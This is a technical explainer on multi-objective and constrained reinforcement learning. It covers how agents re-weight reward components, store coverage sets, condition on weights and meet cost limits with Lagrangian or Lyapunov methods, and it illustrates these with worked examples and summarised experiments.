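Own-best values stay valid when the weights change, because each is calculated from the best possible future for its own component, regardless of the weights. In the two-step example, the own-best values of A are 10 and 12. Under weights (0, 1), the agent correctly values A at 12 and takes it.

Under equal weights, these values give 11 for A, which no policy can achieve. The agent takes A, finds (8, 8) and gets 8, so the error does no harm. If (8, 8) is not available, the agent still values A at 11 and takes it, but it then gets at most 6, from (0, 12), when B would have given 7.

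The next table compares the methods under equal weights. B is worth 7 throughout.

| Values used | Estimate for A | Choice and result | Estimate for A without (8, 8) | Choice and result without (8, 8) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The two stored policies | 6 | B, 7 | 6 | B, 7 |
| Own-best | 11 | A, 8 | 11 | A, 6 |
| Trained on equal weights | 8 | A, 8 | 6 | B, 7 |

Each component's own-best value can come from the stored policy trained on that component. Adding these values combines the 10 from one future with the 12 from another. Generalised policy improvement always takes both components' values from the same future, so its estimate describes an outcome the agent can achieve.

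If the values are exact and the weights are non-negative, the true value of an action under the best policy lies between these two estimates, which for A are 6 and 11. When one action's lower estimate exceeds every other action's upper estimate, that action is the best one, and the agent can choose it without further training. Here, A could be better or worse than B, because B's value of 7 falls within A's range.

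A negative weight makes own-best values misleading in a different way. If the designer wants the agent to avoid something it used to collect, the own-best estimate still assumes the agent will collect as much of it as possible, so the penalty can be far too large.

### Agents with a separate policy network

In the methods described so far, the agent chooses actions directly from its values, so new weights can affect its very next action. In an actor-critic method such as MacGlashan and colleagues' SAC-D, a separate actor network chooses the actions. The weights shape this network during training but are not among its inputs, so changing them afterwards leaves the agent's behaviour exactly as it was. The critic's totals change at once, and they are correct for that existing behaviour under the new weights.

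To change the behaviour, the designer can continue training the actor with the new weights. The critic must keep learning too, because its values describe the old actor. Alternatively, the robot can sample several actions from the actor and take the one with the highest re-weighted value. With accurate values, this does at least as well on average as taking a single sampled action, by the same argument as before. But it can't find an action the actor almost never produces.

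Another option is to build an actor that responds directly to a change in the weights. In *Unified Policy–Value Decomposition for Rapid Adaptation*, Capone, Falorsi and colleagues (2026) express both the critic and the actor as sums of parts multiplied by the same coefficients, so changing the coefficients changes the value estimates and the actions together. They trained a simulated four-legged robot to walk in certain directions, then gave it directions it hadn't practised. The robot walked in the new directions without further training and with only limited loss of performance.

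The network learns the coefficients from a description of the goal, and they are not the designer's reward weights. Blending actions also lacks the guarantee of generalised policy improvement. For example, if one part of the actor would steer left around a pillar and another would steer right, their average may steer straight into it.

### What happened when researchers changed the priorities

*Modular Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning with Decision Values* (Tajmajer, 2018) trained a simulated cleaning robot with a separate deep Q-network for each of three objectives: avoiding collisions, collecting dirt and recharging. Each network learned how valuable each action would be if the robot pursued only that network's objective afterwards. Tajmajer rescaled each network's values to run from 0 to 1 in every state, multiplied them by the objectives' priorities and added them up. Tajmajer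 trained the networks with equal priorities, then tested them with nine other priority settings without further training.

In a second version, each network also learned a *decision value*, a forecast of how much reward or penalty lay ahead for its objective. This added a weight that varied by state, so the collision network counted for more near a wall. Averaged over the nine settings and three objectives, scores fell by 27.5% with decision values and by 69.1% without them. Tajmajer reports that the objective with the highest priority improved by an average of 11.3% with decision values and 4.4% without, although the published scores for the individual settings average 14.7% and 1.0%.

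These percentages overstate how well decision values worked, because they measure each version against its own score at equal priorities. The version with decision values did worse at equal priorities, with a total of −75.9 against −38.5 for the other version. It also had the lower total in five of the nine new settings.

A fall in the overall score isn't necessarily a failure either, since a robot set to ignore collisions should have more of them. Weighting the published scores by the new priorities gives a fairer comparison. By that measure, the robot would have done better keeping its old equal priorities in six of the nine settings without decision values, and in four of the nine with them. The comparison is imperfect because, after rescaling, the priorities no longer measure how much a unit of reward is worth. But the results are consistent with the theory, which doesn't guarantee improvement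 for own-best values.

Some of the failures must have another cause. Without decision values, a robot whose only priority was cleaning scored 33.3 for dirt, down from 51.3 at equal priorities, and one whose only priority was avoiding collisions collided more than it did at equal priorities. When one objective has all the weight, its own-best values are the right ones to use, so these values must have been inaccurate. This may be because each network was trained on the experience of a robot controlled by all three networks, and its input covered only a small area of floor in front of the robot. The input did not include the battery level, although a flat battery ended the run.

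In Barreto and colleagues' 2016 experiments with successor features, the agent kept learning after each change of weights. It moved through four rooms, collecting or avoiding three kinds of object on its way to a goal. The value of each kind changed every 20,000 steps, each time starting a new task, for 250 in all. The agent stored what it learned from each task and applied it to the next through generalised policy improvement. Its average return was more than double that of a method that reused old policies without re-weighting their values. That method's return was about twice that of ordinary Q-learning.

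The 2020 experiment tested new weights without further learning. On a 10 × 10 grid with ten objects of two types, the agent learned one policy for collecting the first type and another for collecting the second. The researchers then gave it weights of (1, −1), so it had to collect the first type and avoid the second. The agent had not trained to avoid either type. But the successor features of the first policy also predict how many objects of the second type it will pick up by accident, so the agent could choose steps that kept this number low.

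According to McGill University's lecture slides *General Value Functions, General Policy Evaluation and General Policy Improvement* (2024), which reprint part of the journal article on this experiment, the agent immediately did about as well as Q-learning did after 60,000 steps of practice on the new task. It reached more than 70% of the performance that Q-learning achieved after a million steps.

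Learning the two original policies had also taken a million steps in total, so the method saves experience only if the weights change repeatedly. The researchers therefore tried 19 weightings, leaving out those that made both types undesirable. The results depended on which policies the agent had stored. Some sets of policies matched Q-learning's best performance on some weightings, even though Q-learning had trained separately on each weighting. Adding policies one at a time tended to improve performance across the whole range, but the researchers had no general rule for choosing which policies to store.

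## Preparing for every weighting, compared with scalarised training

To be prepared for any non-negative weights, an agent needs to store a *coverage set*, a set of policies that contains a best policy for every choice of those weights. Learning such a set can take a lot of training. The designer can instead repeat scalarised training whenever the weights change, train one network that takes the weights as an input, or train a rule that combines a few stored policies.

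Repeating scalarised training is simple, but every new weighting requires another run. Lee, Cho and Park (2026), in *Which Preferences to Train On?*, used 101.94 GPU hours to train a language model separately for eleven weightings of harmlessness and helpfulness, or about 9.3 hours per run. Chen, Hung and colleagues (2026), in *A Reward-Free Viewpoint on Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, trained simulated robots separately for 21 weightings of speed and energy use. Each run took 3 million steps, for a total of 63 million steps per robot.

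*Dynamic Weights in Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning* reports that Natarajan and Tadepalli showed in 2005 that, when the weights change, an agent learns much faster if it starts from the old policy that does best under the new weights.

### Coverage sets and optimistic linear support

Let ψ(π) be the list of expected component totals when an agent follows policy π from the start of a run. The policy is a candidate for the coverage set if there are weights w for which

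w·ψ(π) ≥ w·ψ(π′) for every other policy π′

Generalised policy improvement takes the action with the highest combined value under any stored policy. Alegre, Bazzan and da Silva (2022) prove in *Optimistic Linear Support and Successor Features as a Basis for Optimal Policy Transfer* that this method is optimal for all non-negative weights if the agent has stored a coverage set.

The two-step example from the previous section had four outcomes: (7, 7) for ending the run at once, and (10, 0), (8, 8) and (0, 12) for going on. The coverage set contains a policy for each of the last three. It leaves out (7, 7) because (8, 8) is better on both components. It would also leave out an outcome of (3, 9), which no other outcome beats on both components but which is not the best for any weights. Such outcomes matter only for preferences that are not weighted sums.

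*Optimistic linear support*, which Roijers and colleagues published in 2015, finds a coverage set by training at a few well-chosen weights. Only the ratio between the weights matters, so with two components we can write them as w and 1 − w. Training at w = 1 gives (10, 0), and training at w = 0 gives (0, 12). For any w, these outcomes are worth 10w and 12(1 − w), which are equal at w = 12/22 (about 0.545), where each is worth only about 5.45.

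Training at w = 0.545 finds (8, 8), which is worth 8 at any w. It ties with (10, 0) at w = 0.8 and with (0, 12) at w = 1/3. Training at these two weights finds nothing worth more than 8, so the search ends with three policies after five training runs.

The search can stop there because no other weights could reveal a better policy. Between two neighbouring ties, one policy is the best of the stored policies, and its value is a straight line in w. The optimal value is the highest of many straight lines, one for each possible policy, so it is a convex curve, which never bends downwards. The gap between a convex curve and a straight line is largest at one end of the interval, so if it is zero at both ends, it is zero everywhere between them.

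Before each run, the algorithm can also use convexity to calculate the most that the run could gain, which is the "optimistic" part of the method. After three runs, the optimal value is known to be 12 at w = 0, 8 at 0.545 and 10 at w = 1. A convex curve cannot rise above the straight line between two of its points, so the optimal value is at most 9.56 at w = 1/3 and 9.12 at w = 0.8. The stored policies already achieve 8 at both, so the algorithm trains next at 1/3, where the possible gain is largest, at up to 1.56. A designer who can accept a loss of 1.56 at the worst weights could skip both remaining runs.

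Each of these runs can be ordinary scalarised training. The search needs only the finished policy's component totals, which the designer can measure by averaging over several runs of the policy. The agent needs component values for individual states and actions only if it will switch between policies during a run.

The argument assumes that every run finds the best policy for its weights. It also covers only non-negative weights, so it doesn't apply if a designer later wants the agent to avoid something it used to collect. Adding a copy of that component with its sign reversed would cover this case but would probably enlarge the set.

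The main difficulty is the size of the coverage set. In Minecart, a benchmark in which a cart mines two kinds of ore and burns fuel, the weights divide into seven regions with different best policies. In their 2025 paper on the option keyboard, Alegre and colleagues note that the number of policies in a coverage set often grows exponentially with the number of components. Finding the weights at which policies tie also becomes harder. In *A Generalized Algorithm for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Policy Adaptation*, Yang, Sun and Narasimhan (2019) left optimistic linear support out of their tests with more than three components because they considered it intractable there. The 2025 experiments, however, ran SFOLS, its version for successor features, with as many as eight.

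### One network that takes the weights as input

An agent can learn component values Q(s, a, w) that depend on the weights w, instead of storing separate policies. These values estimate the returns from taking action a and then doing whatever is best for w. Changing the weights therefore changes the assumed later actions as well as how the components add up. In the two-step example, going on has values of (10, 0), (8, 8) or (0, 12), depending on w, whereas re-weighting the values of one fixed policy always uses the same pair.

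The network in *Dynamic Weights* learns with the drQ rule but takes w as an extra input. It trains on each experience twice, once with the current weights and once with weights drawn at random from those it has met before. With only the current weights, it could forget how to act under old ones, and with only random past weights, it would adapt slowly to new ones.

The researchers tested this on Minecart, with the weights as ore and fuel prices. They measured *regret*, the difference between the best possible weighted return and the agent's return. In one test the prices changed abruptly every 50,000 steps, and in the other they drifted continuously. They compared the single network with a method that stored a separate network for each useful policy. Late in training with abrupt changes, average regret was 0.068 for the single network and 0.063 for the stored networks. With drifting prices,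 it was 0.064 for the single network and 0.709 for the stored ones. No stored network had time to learn accurate values before the prices changed, so the agent discarded good new policies in favour of old ones whose estimated values were too high.

These figures depend on which experience the agent stores. Experience gathered under one weighting may be of little use under another, so the researchers kept a second memory of runs with very different component totals. Without it, the single network's regret under abrupt changes was 0.184. The extra memory made little difference under drifting prices, because recent experience already covered similar weights.

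The same experiments offer a fairly direct test of reward decomposition. Two of the networks took the weights as input and trained on randomly drawn past weights, but one predicted every component and the other only the weighted total. When prices changed abruptly, regret was 0.102 with separate components and 0.253 with the total alone. When prices drifted, the figures were 0.149 and 0.267. The researchers also tried adding up own-best values, which did poorly. They argue that this can work only when one component outweighs all the others.

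#### Envelope Q-learning

A network trained in this way can learn a good policy for one weighting and fail to use it for another. Suppose it has learned that the second choice can yield (10, 0) when its input is w = 1 and (0, 12) when its input is w = 0, but for equal weights it still predicts only (2, 2) for the best action. The ordinary update for equal weights then gives continuing a value of 2, although the network has already learned that (0, 12) is possible, which is worth 6 at equal weights.

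*Envelope Q-learning*, which Yang and colleagues introduced, fixes this by searching over weights as well as actions. To update the values for w, it chooses the next action b and a second set of weights v together:

(b, v) = the pair with the highest w·Q(s′, b, v)

target = r + γ Q(s′, b, v)

The weights v determine which future the agent considers, and the weights w determine how much that future is worth. In the example, under equal weights, the future for v = 0 is worth 6 and the future for v = 1 is worth 5, so the update uses the first, (0, 12). Once the network has learned about (8, 8) under any weights, the update can use (8, 8) instead. This is generalised policy improvement inside the learning rule. Each v acts as a stored policy, so all the components still come from the same future. In practice, the update searches only a random sample of weights.

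Yang and colleagues prove that repeated exact updates converge to the optimal combined value for every w. As in the drQ argument, they measure error only in the combined value, and when two outcomes tie on that value, the component values may come from either. Training begins by correcting every component but gradually shifts to correcting only the weighted total, which is easier to optimise. By the end, it no longer penalises an overestimate of one component that cancels an underestimate of another, so a designer who wants to read the components should check them separately.

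The envelope update helped in most tests. In a tree with 64 leaves, each leaf held a fruit with six nutrients and was the best choice for some weights. On a score from 0 to 1 for recovering the coverage set, the envelope update reached 0.987 and the ordinary update 0.914. In a version of Super Mario Bros. with five reward components, the average weighted return was 321 with the envelope update and 163 with the ordinary one, though it varied widely between runs. Both methods were close to optimal on a tree with 32 leaves and clearly worse on one with 128; using a single network avoids storing many policies, but the network still has to learn them.

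#### Weights that training seldom visits

A network normally handles unfamiliar inputs by interpolating between familiar ones, which works badly for component values because they can jump when the weighting changes. In the two-step example, the values of going on jump from (8, 8) to (10, 0) as w passes 0.8. A network that smooths the jump might predict (9, 4), which no policy achieves. At w = 0.7 that prediction is worth 7.5, while the true optimum is 8. If another action were worth 7.8, the agent would wrongly choose it.

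Chen and colleagues tested this by training agents only with equal weights and with all the weight on each component in turn. They then tested the agents on the whole range of weightings. For Q-Pensieve, an earlier weight-conditioned method, the average weighted return on a four-legged robot fell from about 1,810 to 490. The researchers describe a notable decline for both earlier methods, but their published scores are more mixed. Q-Pensieve did equally well on a humanoid with either kind of training, and the other method, PD-MORL, did better on the four-legged robot when trained on fewer weightings.

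The benefit of training on more weightings depends on which ones are sampled. Lee and colleagues put the weights into a language model's prompt, for example as 80% harmless and 20% helpful. Sampling mostly near-equal weights worked well for harmlessness and helpfulness, but for humour and helpfulness it left the model with a narrow range of trade-offs. Sampling near the extremes restored the range. Their method, MAESTRO, therefore adjusts the sampling during training towards weights under which the model currently gets the least reward. It matched or beat three fixed ways of sampling on both pairs of objectives.

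But low reward doesn't always mean that more training is needed. In the two-step example, even a perfect agent earns 12 at w = 0 and only 8 at w = 0.5, so this rule would keep choosing weights near 0.5 after the agent had nothing left to learn. Optimistic linear support chooses weights by how much the agent could still gain, but that requires knowing the optimal value at other weights, which is rarely possible with a language model.

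### Combining fewer policies than a coverage set

A coverage set can contain more policies than an agent needs. In the two-step example, one policy trained on equal weights is enough. That policy goes on and then takes (8, 8), so its values at the start are (8, 8) for going on and (7, 7) for ending the run. Going on has the higher total under any non-negative weights. At the second choice every action ends the run, so each action's values are exactly its rewards, and the agent can take the best action for the current weights.

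The *Option Keyboard Basis*, the method in the 2025 paper, searches for small sets like this. It relies on the option keyboard, in which a learned rule, the *meta-policy*, chooses the weights to apply in each state, given the designer's own weights. The search alternates between training this rule and adding policies for it to combine:

```
train a policy on equal weights and store it
repeat
    train the meta-policy at the extreme weights and at ties
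    list the extreme or tied weights at which some action
        would still beat the meta-policy's choice
    if the list is empty, stop
    train a policy on the listed weights with the most to gain
    store it, and remove any policy the set no longer needs
```

In addition to the guarantee of optimal behaviour, Alegre and colleagues prove that the final set is never larger than the coverage set. They are the same size only if no weighting's best behaviour can be produced by combining policies that are best for other weightings. This happens, for example, when each policy has to go down a different corridor and the corridors never meet. The proof assumes that each new policy is optimal and that training finds an optimal meta-policy whenever the stored policies allow one.

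In experiments, the Option Keyboard Basis came close to the best return on Minecart with two or three stored policies. In another test, a robot arm had to move a block, and the distance to each of several targets was a reward component. The method's lead over SFOLS grew as the number of targets rose from two to eight. Both methods had the same amount of experience for each added policy, and the Option Keyboard Basis spent half of its share on the meta-policy. On a simulated highway, choosing the next weights at random gave worse results than choosing them by possible gain.

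The policy counts are better evidence about training than about memory. The "stored" policies in these experiments shared one weight-conditioned network, so having fewer policies did not mean having fewer networks. The proof does not cover the tested agents, because the researchers stopped each round of meta-policy training after five iterations and looked for better actions only in a sample of past experience.

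The meta-policy also changes what the component values mean. Each stored policy's values are estimated as if the agent will continue with that policy, but the meta-policy may switch to another one a moment later. These values are useful for generating actions, but not for predicting what the agent will do. The meta-policy's own critic learns a value for each component on the assumption that the meta-policy stays in control, so its values do predict the agent's behaviour, and a designer who wants to explain or audit the agent should use them.

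### Learning before the components are known

All the methods described so far need a list of reward components before training. *Reward-free* reinforcement learning instead tries to train an agent to act well under any reward. Chen and colleagues adapted one such method to rewards with several components and called the result MORL-FB.

It gives each policy a code z, a list of numbers, and learns two networks. For each state and action, the network B produces a vector that describes it as a place the agent might later reach. The network F produces a vector that describes where the agent will go after an action if it then follows the policy with code z. The inner product F(s, a, z)·B(s′, a′) estimates how often the agent will later take action a′ in state s′, with later visits counting for less. The value of an action is then the sum of all these expected visits, each multiplied by its reward.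 Given any reward R, the agent computes

z_R = the average of B(s, a) R(s, a) over stored experience

Q(s, a) = F(s, a, z_R)·z_R

and follows the policy with code z_R, which training has made as good as possible for R. When the weights change, the agent only has to recompute the average. It can also calculate the value of a single component i, as F(s, a, z_R)·z_i, where z_i is the same average with that component's reward in place of R. These are same-policy values, because F assumes the policy with code z_R for all of them.

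A designer can even add a component after training, as long as its reward can be calculated from stored experience. Chen and colleagues trained a one-legged hopping robot on forward speed and energy use, then added jump height to the reward without retraining. The robot's average weighted return was about 1,770, compared with 2,360 for an agent trained on all three components from the start. The original reward-free method scored about 20 in the same test.

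Much of this success comes from putting rewards back into the training. MORL-FB chooses codes that correspond to weighted sums of the known components, and it adds a loss that fits the values to observed rewards. With both, the four-legged robot's average weighted return was about 3,430. The return fell to 1,230 with randomly drawn codes and to −1,010 without the added loss. When trained on only a few weightings, MORL-FB still reached 3,110.

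MORL-FB performed best or close to best on the robot tasks. On two simpler benchmarks with discrete actions, envelope Q-learning had slightly higher average returns. Chen and colleagues warn that the method needs better exploration when rewards are rare. An agent that has never reached a place cannot predict how to get there, whatever reward the designer later assigns to that place.

### When scalarised training is the better choice

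The table compares the four approaches when the designer changes the weights or adds a component.

| | New scalarised run | Stored coverage set | Network with weights as input | Option Keyboard Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | One run per weighting | At least one run per policy, plus runs to check ties | One run over many weightings | Usually fewer policies, plus a meta-policy |
| Memory | One policy per weighting kept | Every policy, with component values if the agent is to switch between them | One network | Stored policies and the meta-policy |
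| Changing the weights | Another run | Compare the stored policies | Change the input | Change the input |
| Guarantee | Optimal for its weights if the run succeeds | Optimal for all non-negative weights if the set is complete | Optimal totals with exact updates, but none for a trained network | Optimal for all non-negative weights if all the training succeeds |
| Adding a component | Another run | Measure it for every policy, then continue the search | Usually retrain with a new input and output | Learn its values, continue the search and retrain the meta-policy |

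Some methods take longer than others to switch to new weights, but the difference is usually small compared with training time. Di Ventura and colleagues point out that a weight-conditioned network switches in one step however many behaviours it has learned, while searching through stored policies takes longer with each policy added. Both take far less time than another training run.

A stored coverage set remains partly useful when the designer adds a reward component. The old policies are still the best ones if the new component has a weight of zero, so the search can continue from them. A weight-conditioned network, however, has no input for the new weight. MORL-FB is an exception because its input encodes the whole reward.

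If the weights are known and will stay fixed, *Dynamic Weights* agrees that ordinary training on a single reward is enough. The other approaches would also learn behaviour that nobody will use. If the designer has only two or three weightings in mind, such as one for daytime deliveries and another for the night, a separate training run for each is enough. The resulting policies are easier to test than a single network that can produce hundreds of different behaviours.

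Scalarised training also has an advantage when computing power is scarce, because an agent that practises for many weightings has less practice for each. On Minecart, the network that trained only on random past weights had a regret of 0.102, compared with 0.068 for the one that gave half its training to the current weights. But Lee and colleagues' results suggest that the loss in performance can be small. MAESTRO took 8.95 GPU hours to train for all weightings, slightly less than a single one of the eleven separate runs, and matched or exceeded their results. With enough training, a model dedicated to one weighting should do at least as well as a shared one, so the separate runs had probably not reached their best performance.

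Some components are also harder to predict than their sum. Suppose the number of parcels in a building varies unpredictably from day to day. On a busy day, a delivery robot gets more reward for deliveries but a larger penalty for battery use. With some weights these effects nearly cancel, so the total is easy to learn even though both components are noisy. Opposing errors cancelled in a similar way on Ant, where a single critic had much smaller errors than separate ones. But this advantage lasts only while the weights stay the same. In the Minecart experiments, where the weights changed, the network that predicted only the total did much worse.

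A designer who starts with scalarised training can still prepare for a change of weights by recording the reward components separately. Each finished policy's average total for each component can then be used to calculate what it would earn under the new weights. If there are already runs on either side of those weights, the straight-line bound from optimistic linear support also gives the most that another run could add. In the two-step example, a designer who has trained at w = 0, 0.545 and 1 and then moves to w = 0.8 knows that a new run can add at most 1.12 to a return of 8, and can decide whether that is worth the extra training.

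## Keeping a component within a limit

A designer often knows how much damage is acceptable without knowing what weight to put on it. The people who run the delivery robot's building might accept one collision in every ten runs and, within that limit, want the most deliveries for the least battery. This is a *constrained decision problem*:

maximise over π: V_r(π), subject to V_c(π) ≤ d

Here V_r(π) is the expected total reward from the start of a run under policy π, V_c(π) is the expected total of a cost such as collisions, and d is the limit. A required minimum works the same way with the signs reversed. The limit applies to the average over many runs, so a single run may exceed it. A limit on every step or every run can require a different policy. *It's a matter of timescale* (Mertens, Alegre and colleagues, 2026) shows this with workers exposed to toxic substances.

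### Why a penalty weight does not set a limit

A fixed weight determines how much reward the robot will give up to avoid a collision, but the number of collisions also depends on the alternatives. At the robot's fork, the lobby has a one-in-five chance of a collision and the ramp uses two more units of battery. With a damage weight of 15, the lobby's expected damage counts for 3, so the robot takes the ramp and never collides. In a building where the ramp uses four more units than the lobby, the same robot always takes the lobby and has twice as many collisions as the limit allows.

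In either building, the robot could meet the limit and save some battery by taking the lobby in half its runs, but no damage weight makes it do this. It always prefers the lobby below a certain weight and the ramp above it. Exactly at that weight the two are tied, so the combined value is the same whether the robot takes the lobby half the time or always.

### The Lagrangian method

The usual solution is to adjust the weight on the cost during training until the policy meets the limit. This adjustable weight is the *multiplier* λ, which is never negative, and training uses it in the *Lagrangian*:

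L(π, λ) = V_r(π) − λ [ V_c(π) − d ]

For any fixed λ, this is a weighted sum of reward and cost plus a constant, so an ordinary actor-critic method can maximise it. The method needs a reward critic and a *cost critic*, a value estimate for the component that must stay within the limit. One round goes as follows:

```
run the current policy and record rewards and costs
update the reward critic Q_r and the cost critic Q_c for this policy
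shift the actor towards actions with higher Q_r − λ Q_c
C = the average total cost of recent runs
λ ← max(0, λ + η (C − d))
```

While the policy exceeds the limit, λ rises, which makes actions that add to the limited component less attractive. When the policy is below the limit, λ falls, and it reaches zero if the limit makes no difference. Both critics evaluate the actor's current policy, so their value estimates are for the same policy.

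The two-step example shows how λ behaves. The agent can obtain (10, 0), (8, 8) or (0, 12), and the designer now requires an average of at least 4 of the second component. Suppose the agent finds the best policy in every round, and λ changes by 0.02 for each unit of shortfall or excess. At λ = 0 the agent takes (10, 0), which is 4 short, so λ rises by 0.08. After four such rounds λ is 0.32, and (8, 8) is worth 8 + 0.32 × 8 = 10.56, more than the 10 from (10, 0). The agent switches and exceeds the requirement by 4, so λ drops to 0.24 and (10, 0) is best again. From then on the agent alternates between the two, with an average of (9, 4). This average meets the limit exactly, but the policy breaks it in every other round.

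A designer who stops training and keeps the latest policy may therefore get one that breaks the limit. An actor that changes gradually and chooses actions at random can settle between the two extremes, but this takes time. In *A Lyapunov-based Approach to Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Chow, Nachum and colleagues (2018) point out that the Lagrangian method makes the policy safe only in the long run, with little assurance about the policies used during training, and that its alternating updates are prone to numerical instability.

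Separate critics are useful here because λ keeps changing. A single critic trained on the combined reward would have to relearn its values after every change in λ, while separate critics only have to adjust to changes in the policy.

If the designer lowers the limit from 0.1 collisions to 0.05, neither critic needs correcting, because the limit doesn't affect the current policy's rewards or costs. The designer can also see immediately whether that policy meets the new limit.

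### Meeting a new limit with stored policies

An agent that has stored several policies may be able to meet a new limit without more training. In the two-step example, if the second component must average at least 4, the agent can toss a coin at the start of each run to choose between the policy that gets (10, 0) and the one that gets (8, 8). Its average is then (9, 4). The best single deterministic policy among those stored that meets the minimum gets (8, 8), which is one unit less of the first component.

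If the agent has stored a coverage set, it can use mixtures of this kind to meet any achievable minimum on one component while keeping the other as high as possible. To average 9 on the second component, for example, it can follow the (8, 8) policy in three quarters of its runs and the (0, 12) policy in the rest, which gives an average of (6, 9). This is better than an outcome of (3, 9), which a coverage set leaves out. But if every run had to reach 9, the mixture would fail in three quarters of them, and (3, 9) would be the better choice.

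Feng, Zhang and colleagues' *Safety-Constrained Policy Transfer with Successor Features* (2022) estimates the Lagrange multiplier λ for a new task from stored policies. The algorithm looks up each policy's expected reward and cost under the new task, picks the policy with the highest Lagrangian, and raises or lowers λ depending on whether that policy meets the limit. It repeats these steps until λ settles, without running any policy in the new task. The agent then chooses actions by generalised policy improvement, using λ as the weight on the constrained component.

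Feng and colleagues prove a bound on how much combined value the agent can lose. The bound grows with the error in λ, and it doesn't guarantee that the agent meets the limit. In the two-step example, the right multiplier is 0.25, which makes the Lagrangian 9 for (10, 0), (8, 8) and any mixture of them. An agent that always takes (10, 0) therefore loses no combined value but provides none of the second component. To be sure of meeting the limit, the designer has to fix the proportions of the mixture as well as the multiplier.

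In the experiments, the agent had to avoid traps in a four-room grid, or unsafe regions while controlling a robot arm or a mobile robot. It generally failed less often than with earlier transfer methods. In the four-room grid, estimating λ led to fewer failures than fixing it at 0 or 1, and re-estimating it less often during a run led to more failures.

### Filtering actions by their cost

An agent can use the cost critic as a filter instead of subtracting the cost from the reward. In each state, it discards every action whose cost value exceeds the limit and takes the remaining action with the highest reward value. A new limit takes effect immediately. However, the cost values assume that the agent will follow a particular policy in the future, and the filter changes that policy.

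Suppose a delivery robot can take two shortcuts in every run. Each carries a one-in-five chance of a collision, which doesn't end the run. The first saves 10 units of battery and the second saves 2. The limit is 0.3 collisions per run, and the cost critic has learned its values from a cautious policy that takes neither shortcut. Each shortcut therefore has a cost value of 0.2 and passes the filter, so the robot takes both and averages 0.4 collisions per run. The estimates were correct for the cautious policy, but the robot no longer follows that policy.

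The filter can also be too strict. If the old policy always took the second shortcut, the cost value of the first is 0.4. The filter then blocks the first shortcut, although the robot could safely take it and skip the second.

Retraining the critic on the filtered policy brings the robot within the limit but doesn't lead to the best policy. The second shortcut still has a cost value of 0.2, so the robot always takes it. This raises the cost value of the first shortcut to 0.4, so the filter blocks it. The robot saves 2 units when it could have saved 10.

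In this case, the robot can do better by subtracting the expected cost of its earlier actions from the limit. After the first shortcut only 0.1 is left, so the filter blocks the second. *The impact of environmental stochasticity on value-based multiobjective reinforcement learning* (Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley, 2021) tested this correction in Deep Sea Treasure, where a submarine must balance treasure against travel time. With a limit of 16 steps, its best option is a treasure worth 50 that takes 14 steps to reach. An agent that ignored the time already spent would reach the square above this treasure after 13 steps, then continue to a treasure worth 124 because it was only six steps away. This broke the limit, so the agent learned to avoid the whole route and settle for small treasures near the start. An agent that counted the time already spent learned to fetch the treasure worth 50.

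### A filter that keeps its guarantee

When chance affects what happens next, the agent also has to divide the limit among the possible outcomes. Chow and colleagues do this with a *Lyapunov function*, a tool from control theory for proving that a system remains stable. Here it is a budget L(s) for the cost still to come from each state. The budget at the start is at most d and the budget at the end of a run is zero. A new policy is acceptable if, in every state,

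E[ c + L(s′) ] ≤ L(s)

where c is the cost of the current step and s′ is the next state. The cost of the step and the budget for what follows must together fit within the current budget. The same condition holds in s′, so we can replace L(s′) with the cost of the next step plus the budget after that, and continue to the end of the run. The total expected cost of the new policy is therefore at most L at the start, and so at most d. Unlike the simple filter, this argument doesn't assume that the agent will return to its old policy.

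To set the budgets, the method starts with a policy that already meets the limit. Each state's budget is the limited component's expected future total under that policy, plus a share of the unused limit. In the shortcut example, the cautious policy leaves the whole limit of 0.3 collisions unused. Dividing this equally between the two decisions gives a budget of 0.3 at the first shortcut and 0.15 at the second. The robot may then take each shortcut with a probability of 0.75, which on average causes 0.3 collisions and saves 9 units of battery.

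The method then computes new budgets from the new policy and repeats. Chow and colleagues prove that if the current policy is within the limit, the next one is too, and performs at least as well. They guarantee that the method reaches the best policy only if the starting policy is close enough to it. In the example, taking the first shortcut every time and the second one half the time would also average 0.3 collisions but save 11 units. The robot cannot reach this policy because after one round it has used up the whole limit and the budgets no longer change.

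The proof requires exact values, but Chow and colleagues also tested versions with neural networks on a 25 × 25 grid, where the agent had to reach a goal while crossing obstacles at most once, or at most five times, on average. The agents started from random policies, which might not meet the limit. Once they found a safe policy, their later policies stayed safe. Lagrangian agents often earned less reward and were more likely to break the limit during training. In a separate planning test with a known map, methods that replaced the limit on the total with a stricter condition also stayed safe, but hardly improved on the cautious policy they started from. *Lyapunov-based Safe Policy Optimization for Continuous Control* (2019) addresses continuous actions, for which the original algorithms were poorly suited.

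### Thresholds and chance outcomes

*Thresholded lexicographic ordering* is another way to compare actions under a required minimum. A lexicographic ordering works like a dictionary, comparing the first component and looking at the second only if there is a tie. The thresholded version treats all values of the first component above a threshold T as equal. If U₁ and U₂ are the totals the agent expects for the whole run, including what it has already collected, it compares actions by

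min(U₁, T), then U₂, then U₁

An agent with T = 4 would rank (8, 8) above (10, 0) if the second component came first in the ordering. It would never choose a mixture of the two, because it always takes the action that ranks highest.

Vamplew and colleagues designed a small task called Space Traders to test this rule. A trader flies from planet A to planet B with a shipment and then returns with the payment. A failure on either journey ends the run. The trader should get home as quickly as possible while succeeding in at least 88% of runs.

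| Journey | Route | Chance of success | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A to B | Indirect | 100% | 12 |
| A to B | Direct | 90% | 5.5 |
| A to B | Teleport | 85% | 0 |
| B to A | Indirect | 100% | 10 |
| B to A | Direct | 90% | 7.9 |
| B to A | Teleport | 85% | 0 |

Three of the nine deterministic policies meet the threshold. Taking the indirect route both ways always succeeds and takes 22 units of time. Going out by the indirect route and returning directly succeeds 90% of the time and takes 19.9. Going out directly and returning by the indirect route also succeeds 90% of the time but takes only 14.5, so it is the policy the designer wants.

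The agent doesn't find it, because it chooses its return route using only the values at B. Teleporting from there succeeds 85% of the time, which is too low, so the agent takes the direct route, which succeeds 90% of the time and is faster than the indirect one. With a direct return, a direct outward journey would lower the overall success rate to 81%, so the agent flies out by the indirect route. To choose correctly at B, it would have to account for the runs that failed on the way there. Counting past rewards doesn't help, because the agent receives the reward for success only when it returns home, so it has none of that reward at B, whichever route it took.

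In 12 of 20 training runs, the agent learned to go out indirectly and return directly. Only one run ended with the desired policy, and Vamplew and colleagues attribute that to luck. *A Demonstration of Issues with Value-Based Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* (2020) had already warned that such agents can settle on a policy that is worse than another in one respect and better in none.

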